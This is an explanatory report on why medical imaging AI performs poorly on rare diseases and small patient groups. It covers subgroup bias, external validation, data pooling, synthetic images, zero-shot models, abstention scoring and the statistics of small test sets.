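A shortage of training images can't fully explain why models miss more disease in some groups, including women, who supplied 48 percent of the images in MIMIC-CXR. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the labels come from clinical reports, and that doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups. They also found that the groups with the most missed disease tended to have the fewest false alarms. This pattern is expected if a model gives these patients lower disease scores overall but applies the same threshold to everyone.

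*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation with 117 chest X-ray models. At the two hospitals that recorded race, AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups in any model. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 unaffected images. Models whose image features came from pretraining on race-balanced data showed the same pattern.

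For common findings, checking the threshold for each group may help more than collecting more images. Checking thresholds is much harder for a rare disease. With six cases in a group, one missed case changes the sensitivity by 17 percentage points, which is too much to choose a separate threshold reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues' result may also not hold for a rare disease that looks different in different patients, because they studied 13 broad findings, such as pneumonia and fracture.

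In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their reports without disease labels. On 666 X-rays, it was about as accurate as radiologists on several findings, but its gaps between patient groups were larger than theirs. The researchers then tested it on 48 findings in PadChest, including less common ones. For 31 findings, the share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

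Many of the gaps between women and men could be due to chance. For example, the finding of multiple nodules had 102 cases. If these were split evenly by sex and the model missed 30 percent in each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points. The age gaps are too large and consistent to dismiss as chance, but some of the individual figures are clearly unreliable. For tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes in the neck), the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other, a gap of 100 points, probably because one of the groups was tiny.

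Part of the age gap may come from the model's use of age. In Askari and Golnari (2026), *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removing easily readable information about age, sex and race from the image features reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis.

A model's performance can also appear to differ between groups because disease is more common in one than another. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes how to correct for this by resampling the test set until every group has the same size and prevalence, although this does little for a group with three cases.

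### Six models tested at new hospitals

The six-study review by Suleman and colleagues gives an idea of how much performance changes in a new setting.

| Task | Original test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.91 |
| Bone metastases on CT | Accuracy 92.3% | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Multiple sclerosis on brain MRI | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.933 |
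| Recurrent cancer of the upper throat on MRI | AUROC 0.92 | AUROC 0.88 |
| Neck fractures on CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

Only four of the six have an AUROC for both tests, so the median drop of about 0.03 appears to be based on those four. *SpineMAE*, which presents a different fracture model, reports the missing AUROCs for the neck-fracture model as 0.95 and 0.85. Including them would raise the median drop to 0.04.

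The neck-fracture model's loss of specificity is too large to be chance, even though the external test included only 50 patients without a fracture. The 95 percent confidence interval for its new specificity runs from about 56 to 81 percent. A different threshold would probably not fix the problem, because the AUROC fell too. According to *SpineMAE*, the model also flagged 86 percent of the patients with a fracture in the external test but located only 58 percent of the fractured vertebrae.

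Suleman and colleagues attribute the loss of specificity mainly to the older patients. Their average age was only slightly higher, at 58 years compared with 53.5, but many of the misread scans showed advanced wear of the spine. Age may therefore matter less than the condition of the bones, which a table of patients' ages doesn't show.

The review recommends training on data from several centres, partly because the prostate and bone models, which were trained that way, lost little accuracy. But the neck-fracture model came from a competition with similarly varied data. *Performance of the Winning Algorithms of the RSNA 2022 Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Challenge* describes 3,112 CT scans from 12 institutions on six continents.

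The review's six studies can't establish how patient and scanner diversity affects model performance. They cover different diseases, leave out X-rays, and use only stored examinations. A drop in performance in any one of them could come from the patients, the scanners, the labels or the choice of cases. The review also gives no separate results for rare subtypes.

### Adding hospitals and adding cases

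Collecting data from more hospitals usually adds cases and variety at the same time, so it is hard to know which helped. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *When More is Less*. They trained models for nine chest X-ray labels on one hospital's data, added data from a second hospital, and tested the models on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the four accuracies for sick and healthy patients at each hospital.

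Adding images from a second hospital to the training data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43 percent), even though the test included images from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of images fixed, so that the second hospital added variety without adding data, the share rose to 51 percent.

The likely reason is confounding by hospital. In the study's data, for example, 9.25 percent of CheXpert images showed a pneumothorax, compared with 0.31 percent of PadChest images. A model trained on both can improve its accuracy by giving every CheXpert image a higher pneumothorax score. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that got worse, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others.

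More data nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, which suggests that many models missed most of the cases at one hospital. A lower threshold for flagging the disease might have changed the comparison. Zech and colleagues' results are more favourable to pooling. Their combined model scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models each trained at a single hospital, although the confidence intervals overlap.

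Compton and colleagues equalised prevalence between the hospitals by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence. This improved results in 45 of the 47 comparisons that had got worse, but the two-hospital model then beat the one-hospital model in only 33 of those.

Balancing disease prevalence across hospitals discards a lot of data when the disease is rare. Suppose a referral centre has 100 cases among 1,000 patients and a general hospital has 10 among 10,000. To match the centre's prevalence of 10 percent, the developer would have to discard 9,900 of the general hospital's 9,990 healthy patients. The remaining 90 would show much less of the normal variation among that hospital's patients.

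Similar problems occur outside chest X-rays. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that models trained on brain scans from two sites were less accurate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder than models trained on either site alone. For photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* recommends using many devices only if there are enough samples and each device covers a balanced mix of conditions and diagnoses.

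### Making the images more alike

Augmentation alters training images to imitate variety, for example by changing brightness or adding blur and noise. It can help a model ignore differences between scanners if the alterations resemble those differences. In the review's multiple sclerosis study, training with computer-generated lesions raised the external AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933. When Pritha and colleagues varied brightness, blur and noise, their deep learning model's score on new scanners went from 0.646 to 0.609, a difference that could be due to chance.

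Harmonisation removes differences between scanners. A common method, ComBat, shifts and rescales each image measurement so that its average and spread match across scanners. This can also remove signs of disease. Suppose a measurement is 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, and 10 percent of patients on scanner A are sick but 50 percent of those on scanner B. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting each scanner's average gives a sick patient 0.9 on scanner A but 0.5 on scanner B, which creates a difference between scanners that wasn't there before.

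ComBat can account for known diagnoses, but a new patient's diagnosis is what the model has to predict. ComBat also needs a batch of scans from a new scanner before it can adjust them. In the liver study, a program could still identify the scanner almost perfectly after harmonisation (AUROC 0.999). *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (2026) notes that the source of brain scans also remains recognisable after standard preprocessing.

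Training a model to make its features less informative about the scanner doesn't guarantee better results. Pritha and colleagues trained one version of their model this way, and it scored 0.640 on new scanners, about the same as before. Across 13 sets of image features, they found no significant link between how easily the scanner could be identified from the features and how well the model worked on a new scanner.

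### Variety in common diseases

A model trained on a large, varied collection of common diseases can learn skills that also help with rare ones, such as ignoring brightness or recognising a normal heart in both old and young patients. But the cases of the rare disease must be varied too. If ten hospitals each supply 10,000 images and pneumonia is equally common at all of them, knowing which hospital an image came from doesn't help a model predict pneumonia. If the collection also includes ten cases of a rare tumour, eight of them from one referral centre among the ten hospitals, then knowing the hospital does help predict the tumour, because that centre supplied 80% of the tumour cases but only about 10% of all the images.

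The model probably already has features that identify the centre. Compton and colleagues found that features from every disease model they trained could distinguish hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the training data. A classifier for the rare tumour can use these features without having to learn them. Even without a referral centre, ten cases scattered at random among ten hospitals of equal size would leave three or four hospitals with none.

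Scanner differences also affect diseases differently. Thick CT slices may leave a large pneumonia clearly visible but blur a small tumour into the surrounding tissue. Learning to find pneumonia on thick slices does not teach a model what the tumour looks like on them. The same applies to patient differences. De Almeida and colleagues cite a model for recognising rare syndromes from faces that did worse in non-white populations. A large collection of faces without those syndromes would not show how the syndromes look in patients missing from the training data.

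Hospitals can adapt a model with their own images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), on chest X-rays in Thailand, cites earlier work by the same team in which local adaptation closed much of the performance gap for Thai patients. A hospital can collect enough cases of a common disease for this within months, but a hospital that sees one case of a rare disease a year would need a decade to collect ten and might replace its scanner during that time.

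## Pretraining, synthetic images and general-purpose models

Developers have four main ways to work with few or no cases of a rare disease. They can start from a model already trained on other images, generate artificial cases, train a model on normal scans so that anything unusual stands out, or match images with a written description of the disease. General-purpose language models that accept images, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, may also recognise a disease they weren't specifically trained to find, because they were trained on so much text and so many images.

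### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining fits a model to a large collection of images before it is trained on the rare disease. Pretraining can use any task with plentiful correct answers, such as naming objects in photographs, scoring common findings on X-rays, or filling in hidden parts of an image. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on the few cases they have, often with most of the weights frozen. A foundation model is pretrained on data broad enough to serve many later tasks.

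A pretrained model doesn't have to learn from ten patients what a rib or a blood vessel looks like. But it only develops features that help with its pretraining task. If a rare disease appears as a faint texture that doesn't help identify any common finding, the early layers may discard the texture, and a new final layer can't recover it.

Freezing the features doesn't prevent memorisation either. If the frozen layers turn each image into 1,024 numbers, a final layer trained on ten cases and 500 controls can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Penalising large weights helps, but developers need validation cases to choose the size of the penalty.

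All six leading entries in the main task of CXR-LT 2026 used pretrained networks. The team in fourth place started from Ark+, a foundation model pretrained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, while the team in third place started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Dong and colleagues report these average precision scores:

| Findings | Third place (photographs) | Fourth place (X-rays) |
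|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.695 | 0.690 |
| Medium | 0.424 | 0.429 |
| Rare | 0.435 | 0.359 |
| Very rare | 0.381 | 0.347 |

The two entries performed about equally on common and moderately common findings, but the one pretrained on X-rays did worse on rare ones. The teams also used different networks and image sizes, and the organisers warn that the ranking compares complete systems. The winning team had also pretrained its network on X-rays, so the result isn't a reason to avoid this method, but pretraining on even 700,000 X-rays doesn't guarantee an advantage on rare findings.

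### Generating more cases

A generator is a model that produces new images resembling its training images. Developers can train one on thousands of normal scans and ten cases of a rare tumour, then use it to produce thousands of artificial cases of that tumour.

Synthetic images can vary in everything the generator has learned from normal scans, such as body size, anatomy and scanner. This variety can remove shortcuts that a model might otherwise learn. If eight of ten real tumours came from one referral centre, for example, developers can insert artificial tumours into scans from every hospital so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

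The generator can't supply forms of the disease that are missing from the ten cases. Suppose one patient in ten has a fluid-filled tumour instead of a solid one. The chance that ten randomly chosen patients include no fluid-filled tumour is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The generator would then learn only from solid tumours, and 10,000 artificial cases would most likely all show solid ones. A model trained on them could miss fluid-filled tumours, yet might score almost perfectly on test images from the same generator.

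If doctors know how a disease varies, developers can specify that variation by hand when they generate synthetic images. In the multiple sclerosis study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, adding computer-generated lesions improved performance on external data. Multiple sclerosis suits this method because doctors have seen many patients and know where the lesions appear and how large they grow. If a disease has only a few dozen recorded cases, nobody may know how much it varies.

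Artificial images can also introduce a shortcut. Generators often leave traces, such as an overly smooth texture or a faint edge around an inserted tumour. If every positive image is artificial and every negative image is real, a model can separate them by these traces without learning anything about tumours. Developers can reduce the problem by passing the negative images through the same generator.

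### Learning from normal scans

An anomaly detector can be trained without any cases of the disease. One common design compresses a scan into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the scan from that list. After training on normal scans, it should rebuild normal anatomy well and everything else badly, so the difference between the scan and its reconstruction can serve as an anomaly score. A heart on the right side of the chest should get a high score even if the training set contained none.

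Small lesions are much harder to detect. Suppose a tumour covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 512 by 512 image and is 0.3 brighter than normal tissue, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reconstruction leaves the tumour out, the average squared error rises by 100/262,144 × 0.3², or about 0.00003. An ordinary reconstruction error of 0.02 in every pixel adds 0.0004, nearly 12 times as much, so normal differences between patients can easily hide the tumour.

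Scoring small patches separately makes the tumour stand out more, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. The same image contains 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the detector wrongly flags one normal patch in 1,000, and errors in different patches are independent, about 64 percent of normal images will have at least one flagged patch. A more powerful network would rebuild normal anatomy more accurately, but it might also rebuild the tumour.

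An anomaly score doesn't identify the disease. Pacemakers, old fractures and harmless variants are also unusual, and together they are far more common than any one rare disease. If 10 percent of patients have one of these findings and 1 in 10,000 has the disease, even a perfect anomaly detector flags about 1,000 other patients for every patient with the disease.

### Matching images to descriptions

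Zero-shot recognition means identifying a finding for which the model received no labelled training images. Developers usually train an image network and a text network together on X-rays and their reports, so that an X-ray and its own report produce similar lists of numbers, while an X-ray and another patient's report produce different ones.

To look for a goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), the program compares a new X-ray with two sentences, such as "there is a goitre" and "there is no goitre". If the similarities are s₁ and s₀, the score is

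e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₀/τ))

where τ is a small constant, often about 0.01. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 give a score of 0.95. If a different wording of the second sentence raises its similarity from 0.27 to 0.31, the score falls to 0.27. Developers often average over several wordings for this reason.

The second task of CXR-LT 2026 tested this kind of recognition on six findings whose labels the organisers had withheld. Teams could use models pretrained on images and reports but could not train on labelled examples of the six findings from any source. Each of the 384 test X-rays showed at least one of the findings, so the models never had to recognise a normal chest.

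| Place | AUROC | Mean average precision | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.807 | 0.432 | 0.102 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.671 | 0.311 | 0.486 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.224 | 0.385 | 0.182 |

At the fixed threshold, the winning model missed, on average, about 90 percent of the cases of each finding. Its AUROC suggests that a lower threshold would have caught many of them. But developers have no cases from which to choose a threshold for a disease that is truly new to them.

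Cho, Kim and colleagues, who came second, partly worked around the lack of cases. They hid six of the 30 labelled findings, trained on the other 24, and checked which settings worked best on the hidden six. They did this with three different sets of findings. The method helps with a new disease only if that disease behaves like the hidden findings.

The next table gives average precision for each finding. The column for random ranking shows the average score that randomly ordered images would get. (For very rare findings this is noticeably higher than the prevalence, because a case that lands near the top by luck raises the score a lot.)

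| Finding | Test images with it | Random ranking | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.715 | 0.878 | 0.737 | 0.606 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.107 | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.253 |
| Goitre | 36 | 0.107 | 0.617 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.079 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.291 |
| Osteopenia | 14 | 0.050 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
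| Infarction | 3 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

The winner's scores range from 0.878 for scoliosis to 0.023 for infarction, but much of that spread reflects how common each finding was in the test. Scoliosis was present in 71 percent of the images, so random ranking would score 0.715, and the third-placed model scored below that. The winner closed 57 percent of the gap between random and perfect ranking for scoliosis and goitre, 60 percent for bulla, 25 percent for adenopathy, 8 percent for osteopenia and almost none for infarction.

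Three infarction images are too few to judge any model. The poor result for osteopenia may have to do with image size. All three teams shrank the PadChest X-rays from an average of about 2,691 by 2,535 pixels to 224 by 224. Each new pixel therefore replaces about 136 original ones, which probably erases much of the fine bone texture but leaves a large air pocket visible.

The models may also have learned from reports that described these findings. The two leading teams used models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. The 2024 competition used the same archive and had already tested five of the six findings, so at least some of the archive's reports must mention those five. A disease that appears in almost no reports would be a harder test.

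Small changes to the test images also lowered the winner's scores. When the organisers resized the images by 10 percent, shifted them and added noise to about half, mean average precision fell from 0.432 to 0.360 and sensitivity from 0.102 to 0.054.

Image–text matching can work much better when many reports describe the findings. Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published DAMO RADAR in *Science* in September 2026. The model learned to recognise 146 abdominal conditions from CT scans and their reports. According to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), ordinary matching worked poorly because small abnormalities were hard to pick out among the organs. RADAR instead matches each organ with the part of the report that describes it.

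RADAR's mean AUROC was 0.913 in the internal test and about 0.895 at eight other centres. In a reading test, it was more accurate on average than 23 of 26 radiologists. This is impressive for one model, especially since the institute's earlier single-cancer models each took two to three years to build. But the mean AUROC doesn't show how well RADAR recognises the rarest conditions.

### General-purpose models on hard cases

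Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a set of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version, in September 2025, had 50 cases with X-rays, CT or MRI scans. Radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30 percent.

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that Google's new model scored 51 percent on the same cases. Three further runs with more computation averaged 57 percent. Gemini beat the trainees by only 3 points out of 50 in the first run, and the three further runs ranged from 26 to 30 points, so the exact order is uncertain. Its improvement over GPT-5 was much larger. The laboratory had kept the cases private, so Gemini is unlikely to have memorised them.

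A hard case can involve a common disease. GPT-5 misdiagnosed a case of acute appendicitis, one of the most common abdominal emergencies, which Gemini diagnosed correctly. GPT-5 failed to locate the appendix reliably and diagnosed a different bowel problem. A test of 50 varied cases will also contain at most one or two examples of any one rare disease.

In 2026, version 2.0 compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists. On the main score, which also takes confidence into account, the radiologists reached 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 758. Newer models may well do better, given how quickly the best score on the first version rose.

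### Diagnosis from a written history

General-purpose models do better when much of the evidence is in writing. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases. The questions came from published case reports, with an average of 4.5 images each. For the diagnosis questions, models received the patient's story and the images. The researchers removed the abstract and conclusion, and masked the disease name and image captions.

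Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.6 out of 100 on diagnosis and GPT-5 scored 75.9, which is high for diseases that most doctors never see. However, the researchers report no results without the images, so it is unclear how much the images contributed. A patient's age, symptoms and blood tests can point strongly to one disease even without a scan.

Another set of questions depended more on the images. The models had to describe findings in images of different types, such as a scan and a microscope slide, and explain how the findings fit together. GPT-5 scored 70.8, but GPT-4o scored 15.6, compared with 62.5 on diagnosis. The best of the nine medical models, MedGemma 27B, scored 27.3.

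Ning and colleagues suspect that medical fine-tuning helps a model recall common patterns but weakens its ability to combine several images. The medical models were also far smaller than the best general ones, which could explain much of the gap between them. Lingshu, a medical model, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general one, allow a fairer comparison because each has about 32 billion weights. Lingshu scored higher on diagnosis (49.8 to 46.9) but lower on combining images (8.7 to 21.2), which fits Ning and colleagues' explanation. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and reference answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.

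In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays the roles of five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that the system was right on about 83 percent of 304 very hard written cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 36 percent for physicians who could look things up.

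One of the patients kept falling and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disease and ordered one test after another. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. This is very good medical reasoning about a rare disease, but it didn't require finding anything on a scan. The benchmark provides its evidence in words, so the system gets someone else's description of a scan instead of the image.

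EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish the system's effects on patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Models can even answer many image questions without the image. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested language models on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training. The best model got 94.8 percent of all questions right. The odds of a correct answer on image questions were 0.33 times those on other questions when the model received the image, and 0.11 times when it didn't. At these ratios, a model that gets 95 percent of the other questions right would get about 86 percent of image questions right with the image and 68 percent without it. The text of the question must often contain much of the information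 needed to answer it.

### Cases the models may have read

Published case reports and teaching cases may also be in a model's training data. The case reports used in *MMRareBench* appeared in a free online archive between 2005 and 2025. Even when a question masks the diagnosis, a model trained on the original article may be able to reproduce that diagnosis from an unusual combination of symptoms alone.

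*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that public cases overstate how well models diagnose rare diseases. It compares 360 public teaching cases from Eurorad, a European collection, with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases in the routine cases when given only the patient's history.

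Either memorisation or the choice of cases would produce this reversal. Teachers select rare cases with typical signs, whereas rare cases in routine practice may be much less clear. The language of the histories does not seem to be the cause, since translating the Chinese histories into English lowered the scores slightly. All ten models were fairly old, with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash among the newest, so the scores themselves are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

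### Finding the lesion in a full scan

The same benchmark separated the reading of a scan from the reasoning that follows. The models first received only the patient's history, then the history with key images chosen by a radiologist. The key images raised every model's score, by 20 to 139 percent. For the routine cases, the researchers also replaced the key images with whole CT or MRI series, and all eight models that could process the full series scored 5 to 31 percent lower.

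When a radiologist picks the key images for a test, the model only has to name the abnormality. Finding it is much of the difficulty, because a CT scan can contain hundreds of slices and a small tumour may appear on three of them.

*ABRA* (2026) tested models that operate radiology viewing software. Ten models scored 0.69 to 1.00 when they were given the correct lesion markings and only had to pass them on, but 0.00 to 0.25 when they had to mark the lesions themselves. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.98 to 0.03. So the models could operate the software well enough, but most almost never marked the lesions correctly. A strict rule about the exact position may explain part of the drop.

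General-purpose models have trailed specialists even on selected images. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images from Radiopaedia, a public teaching site. Expert neuroradiologists answered 91.5 percent correctly, compared with about 68 percent for GPT-5 and about 70 percent for Gemini 2.5. Some of these cases could have been in the models' training data, and the questions came with answer options, which a radiologist reading a new scan does not have.

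### Answering "I don't know"

A model that can't recognise a rare disease can still be safe if it abstains and passes the scan to a radiologist. Ordinary accuracy scores discourage abstention because it earns no credit, while a guess is sometimes correct.

For each case in RadLE 2.0, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model scores better by abstaining than by being confidently wrong.

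With 2,000 points for 200 cases, each case is worth up to 10. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, an answer at full confidence earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. A model that answers all 200 cases at full confidence and gets half of them right scores zero. Suppose it instead answers only the 100 cases it finds easiest, gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the rest. It makes fewer correct diagnoses but scores 600.

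The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. The open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. A separate index of how well models hand over cases combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success in passing on uncertain ones. Counting the share handled alone prevents a model from scoring well by abstaining on every case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first.

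If lower confidence shrinks the gain and the loss in proportion, a model scores best on average by claiming full confidence whenever *p*, its chance of being right, is above 0.5, which a hospital would not want. For example, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right earns an average of 4 points at full confidence but only 2 at half confidence.

A hospital would also want a higher cut-off for serious diseases. Suppose *p* is the probability that the model is right, *W* is the loss from a wrong answer, and *R* is the loss from referring the case to a radiologist. The model should answer only if (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *R*, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − *R*/*W*. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a referral, *p* must be above 95 percent.

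For rare diseases, abstention helps only if the model's confidence drops on unfamiliar scans. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans, ten of which show a rare disease it can't recognise, and refers the 2,000 it is least confident about to a radiologist. If its confidence is unrelated to the disease, the referred scans will include about two of the ten. If the disease usually lowers its confidence, the same number of referrals may include eight.

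## How overall scores conceal failure on rare cases

A model can miss every case of a rare disease and still get a good overall score, because the score is an average in which rare cases have little weight. Developers can report the rare cases separately, but a result based on ten cases, or on one, is very imprecise.

### Shares and sensitivities

If a label covers several subclasses, the overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

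overall sensitivity = (share₁ × sensitivity₁) + (share₂ × sensitivity₂) + …

Suppose 98 percent of positive cases are a common type of cancer and 2 percent are a rare type, and a model detects 95 percent of each. If the model instead missed every case of the rare type, its overall sensitivity would be 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1 percent, down only 1.9 percentage points from 95 percent.

Few tests could detect such a small drop. With 500 cancers in the test set, ten of them rare, the 95 percent confidence interval around a sensitivity of 95 percent extends about 2 points in each direction. A software update could hide the failure completely. If a new version detects 97.5 percent of the common type and none of the rare type, its overall sensitivity is 95.6 percent, which looks like a slight improvement.

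The Adelaide hip-fracture model could have reached its overall sensitivity of 98.1 percent while missing every case of a fracture type that made up 1.9 percent of all fractures.

### Ten jaw tumours

*AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *BMC Oral Health* in which researchers trained a classifier to sort lesions into abscesses, cysts and tumours. It used panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one wide image, and the researchers checked the diagnoses against pathology reports. The classifier was right for 96.4 percent of its training images but only 71.1 percent of 90 held-out cases. Of those cases, it recognised 87.5 percent of the abscesses, 72.5 percent of the cysts and none of the tumours.

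These percentages fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours. The table gives the resulting counts and the 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from them.

| Lesion | Cases | Correct | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abscess | 40 | 35 | 87.5% | 73–96% |
| Cyst | 40 | 29 | 72.5% | 56–85% |
| Tumour | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0–31% |
| All | 90 | 64 | 71.1% | 61–80% |

The study's published balanced accuracy of 53.3 percent matches the counts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the three classes, here (87.5 + 72.5 + 0)/3. It is much lower than the ordinary accuracy because tumour recall counts for a third of it, although tumours are only a ninth of the cases.

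Ordinary accuracy rises as the disease that a model can't recognise makes up less of the test set. If only 2 percent of the cases here had been tumours, with 49 percent abscesses and 49 percent cysts, accuracy would have risen to 78.4 percent with the same three recalls.

The tumours explain only part of the drop from 96.4 to 71.1 percent. Of the classifier's 26 mistakes, 16 were on abscesses and cysts. Without the tumours, its accuracy would still have been only 80 percent, so it was much worse at reading new images of any kind than the images it was trained on.

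The researchers also trained a second model to outline each lesion and name its type. It located 6 of the 10 tumours and named 3 (30 percent) correctly. It named 32.5 percent of the cysts correctly, so it was poor at both, and only the classifier failed on tumours in particular. This weakens Yesil's argument that when two different networks fail on the same disease, the fault lies in the data and not in the code. A shortage of tumour images is still a likely cause of the classifier's failure, and the tumours' appearance may be another. According to *Artificial intelligence for the detection and diagnosis of oral and maxillofacial lesions*, tumours that arise from tooth-forming tissue are less common than jaw cysts and can look like them on a scan.

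Yesil calls the test a "real-world evaluation", but it used stored images that the researchers had set aside. The test is good evidence about scarce data and misleading averages, though it can't show how the classifier would perform with patients in a clinic.

### What ten cases can establish

If a model's true sensitivity is *s*, the chance that it misses ten cases in a row is (1 − *s*)¹⁰. This chance falls to 2.5 percent when *s* is about 0.31, so the upper end of the interval for the tumours is about 31 percent. The classifier might detect 31 percent of jaw tumours and have missed these ten by bad luck, but even that sensitivity would be far too low.

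Ten cases are therefore enough to show that a model is very poor. If a model truly detected 90 percent of cases, it would have about a 1 in 600 chance of finding five or fewer out of ten. But ten cases are too few to show that a model is good. The next table gives the interval when a model detects exactly 90 percent of the positives in a test. It also gives the number of unselected examinations that would contain that many positives on average, if 1 examination in 5,000 shows the disease.

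| Positive cases | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity | Examinations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55–100% | 50,000 |
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% | 100,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% | 250,000 |
| 140 | 126 | 84–94% | 700,000 |

The usual formula for the number of positives is

*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90 percent and a margin of 5 points, it gives 139 positives, or 695,000 examinations. The Spanish hospital behind PadChest, at about 12,000 chest X-rays a year, would need 58 years to collect them. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many.

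The method used to calculate the interval also matters when there are so few cases. The intervals above come from the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. The approximate Wilson method gives an upper limit of 28 percent for the tumours instead of 31. The simplest textbook formula, the Wald interval, gives 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that ten misses are enough to prove the model can never detect a tumour.

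André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how far such intervals can be trusted. For classification, they fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs, using 19 models on each of 12 medical imaging tasks. They treated each distribution as the truth, so they knew the model's real performance. Then they drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and counted how often the interval contained the true value. A 95 percent interval should do so 95 percent of the time.

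With ten test cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy came close to that target. The percentile bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing cases at random from the test set, reached about 91 percent. The exact method was conservative, with intervals somewhat wider than necessary. By 25 cases, Wilson and the bootstrap differed little. At ten cases, though, the typical interval was about 50 percentage points wide, and a better formula can't narrow it much.

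### Half the test set positive

Most developers cannot collect 695,000 examinations, so they usually gather positive cases separately and add a convenient number of unaffected patients. This lets them estimate sensitivity, but the share of positives in the test set no longer matches the share in practice, so the positive predictive value calculated from it can be far too high.

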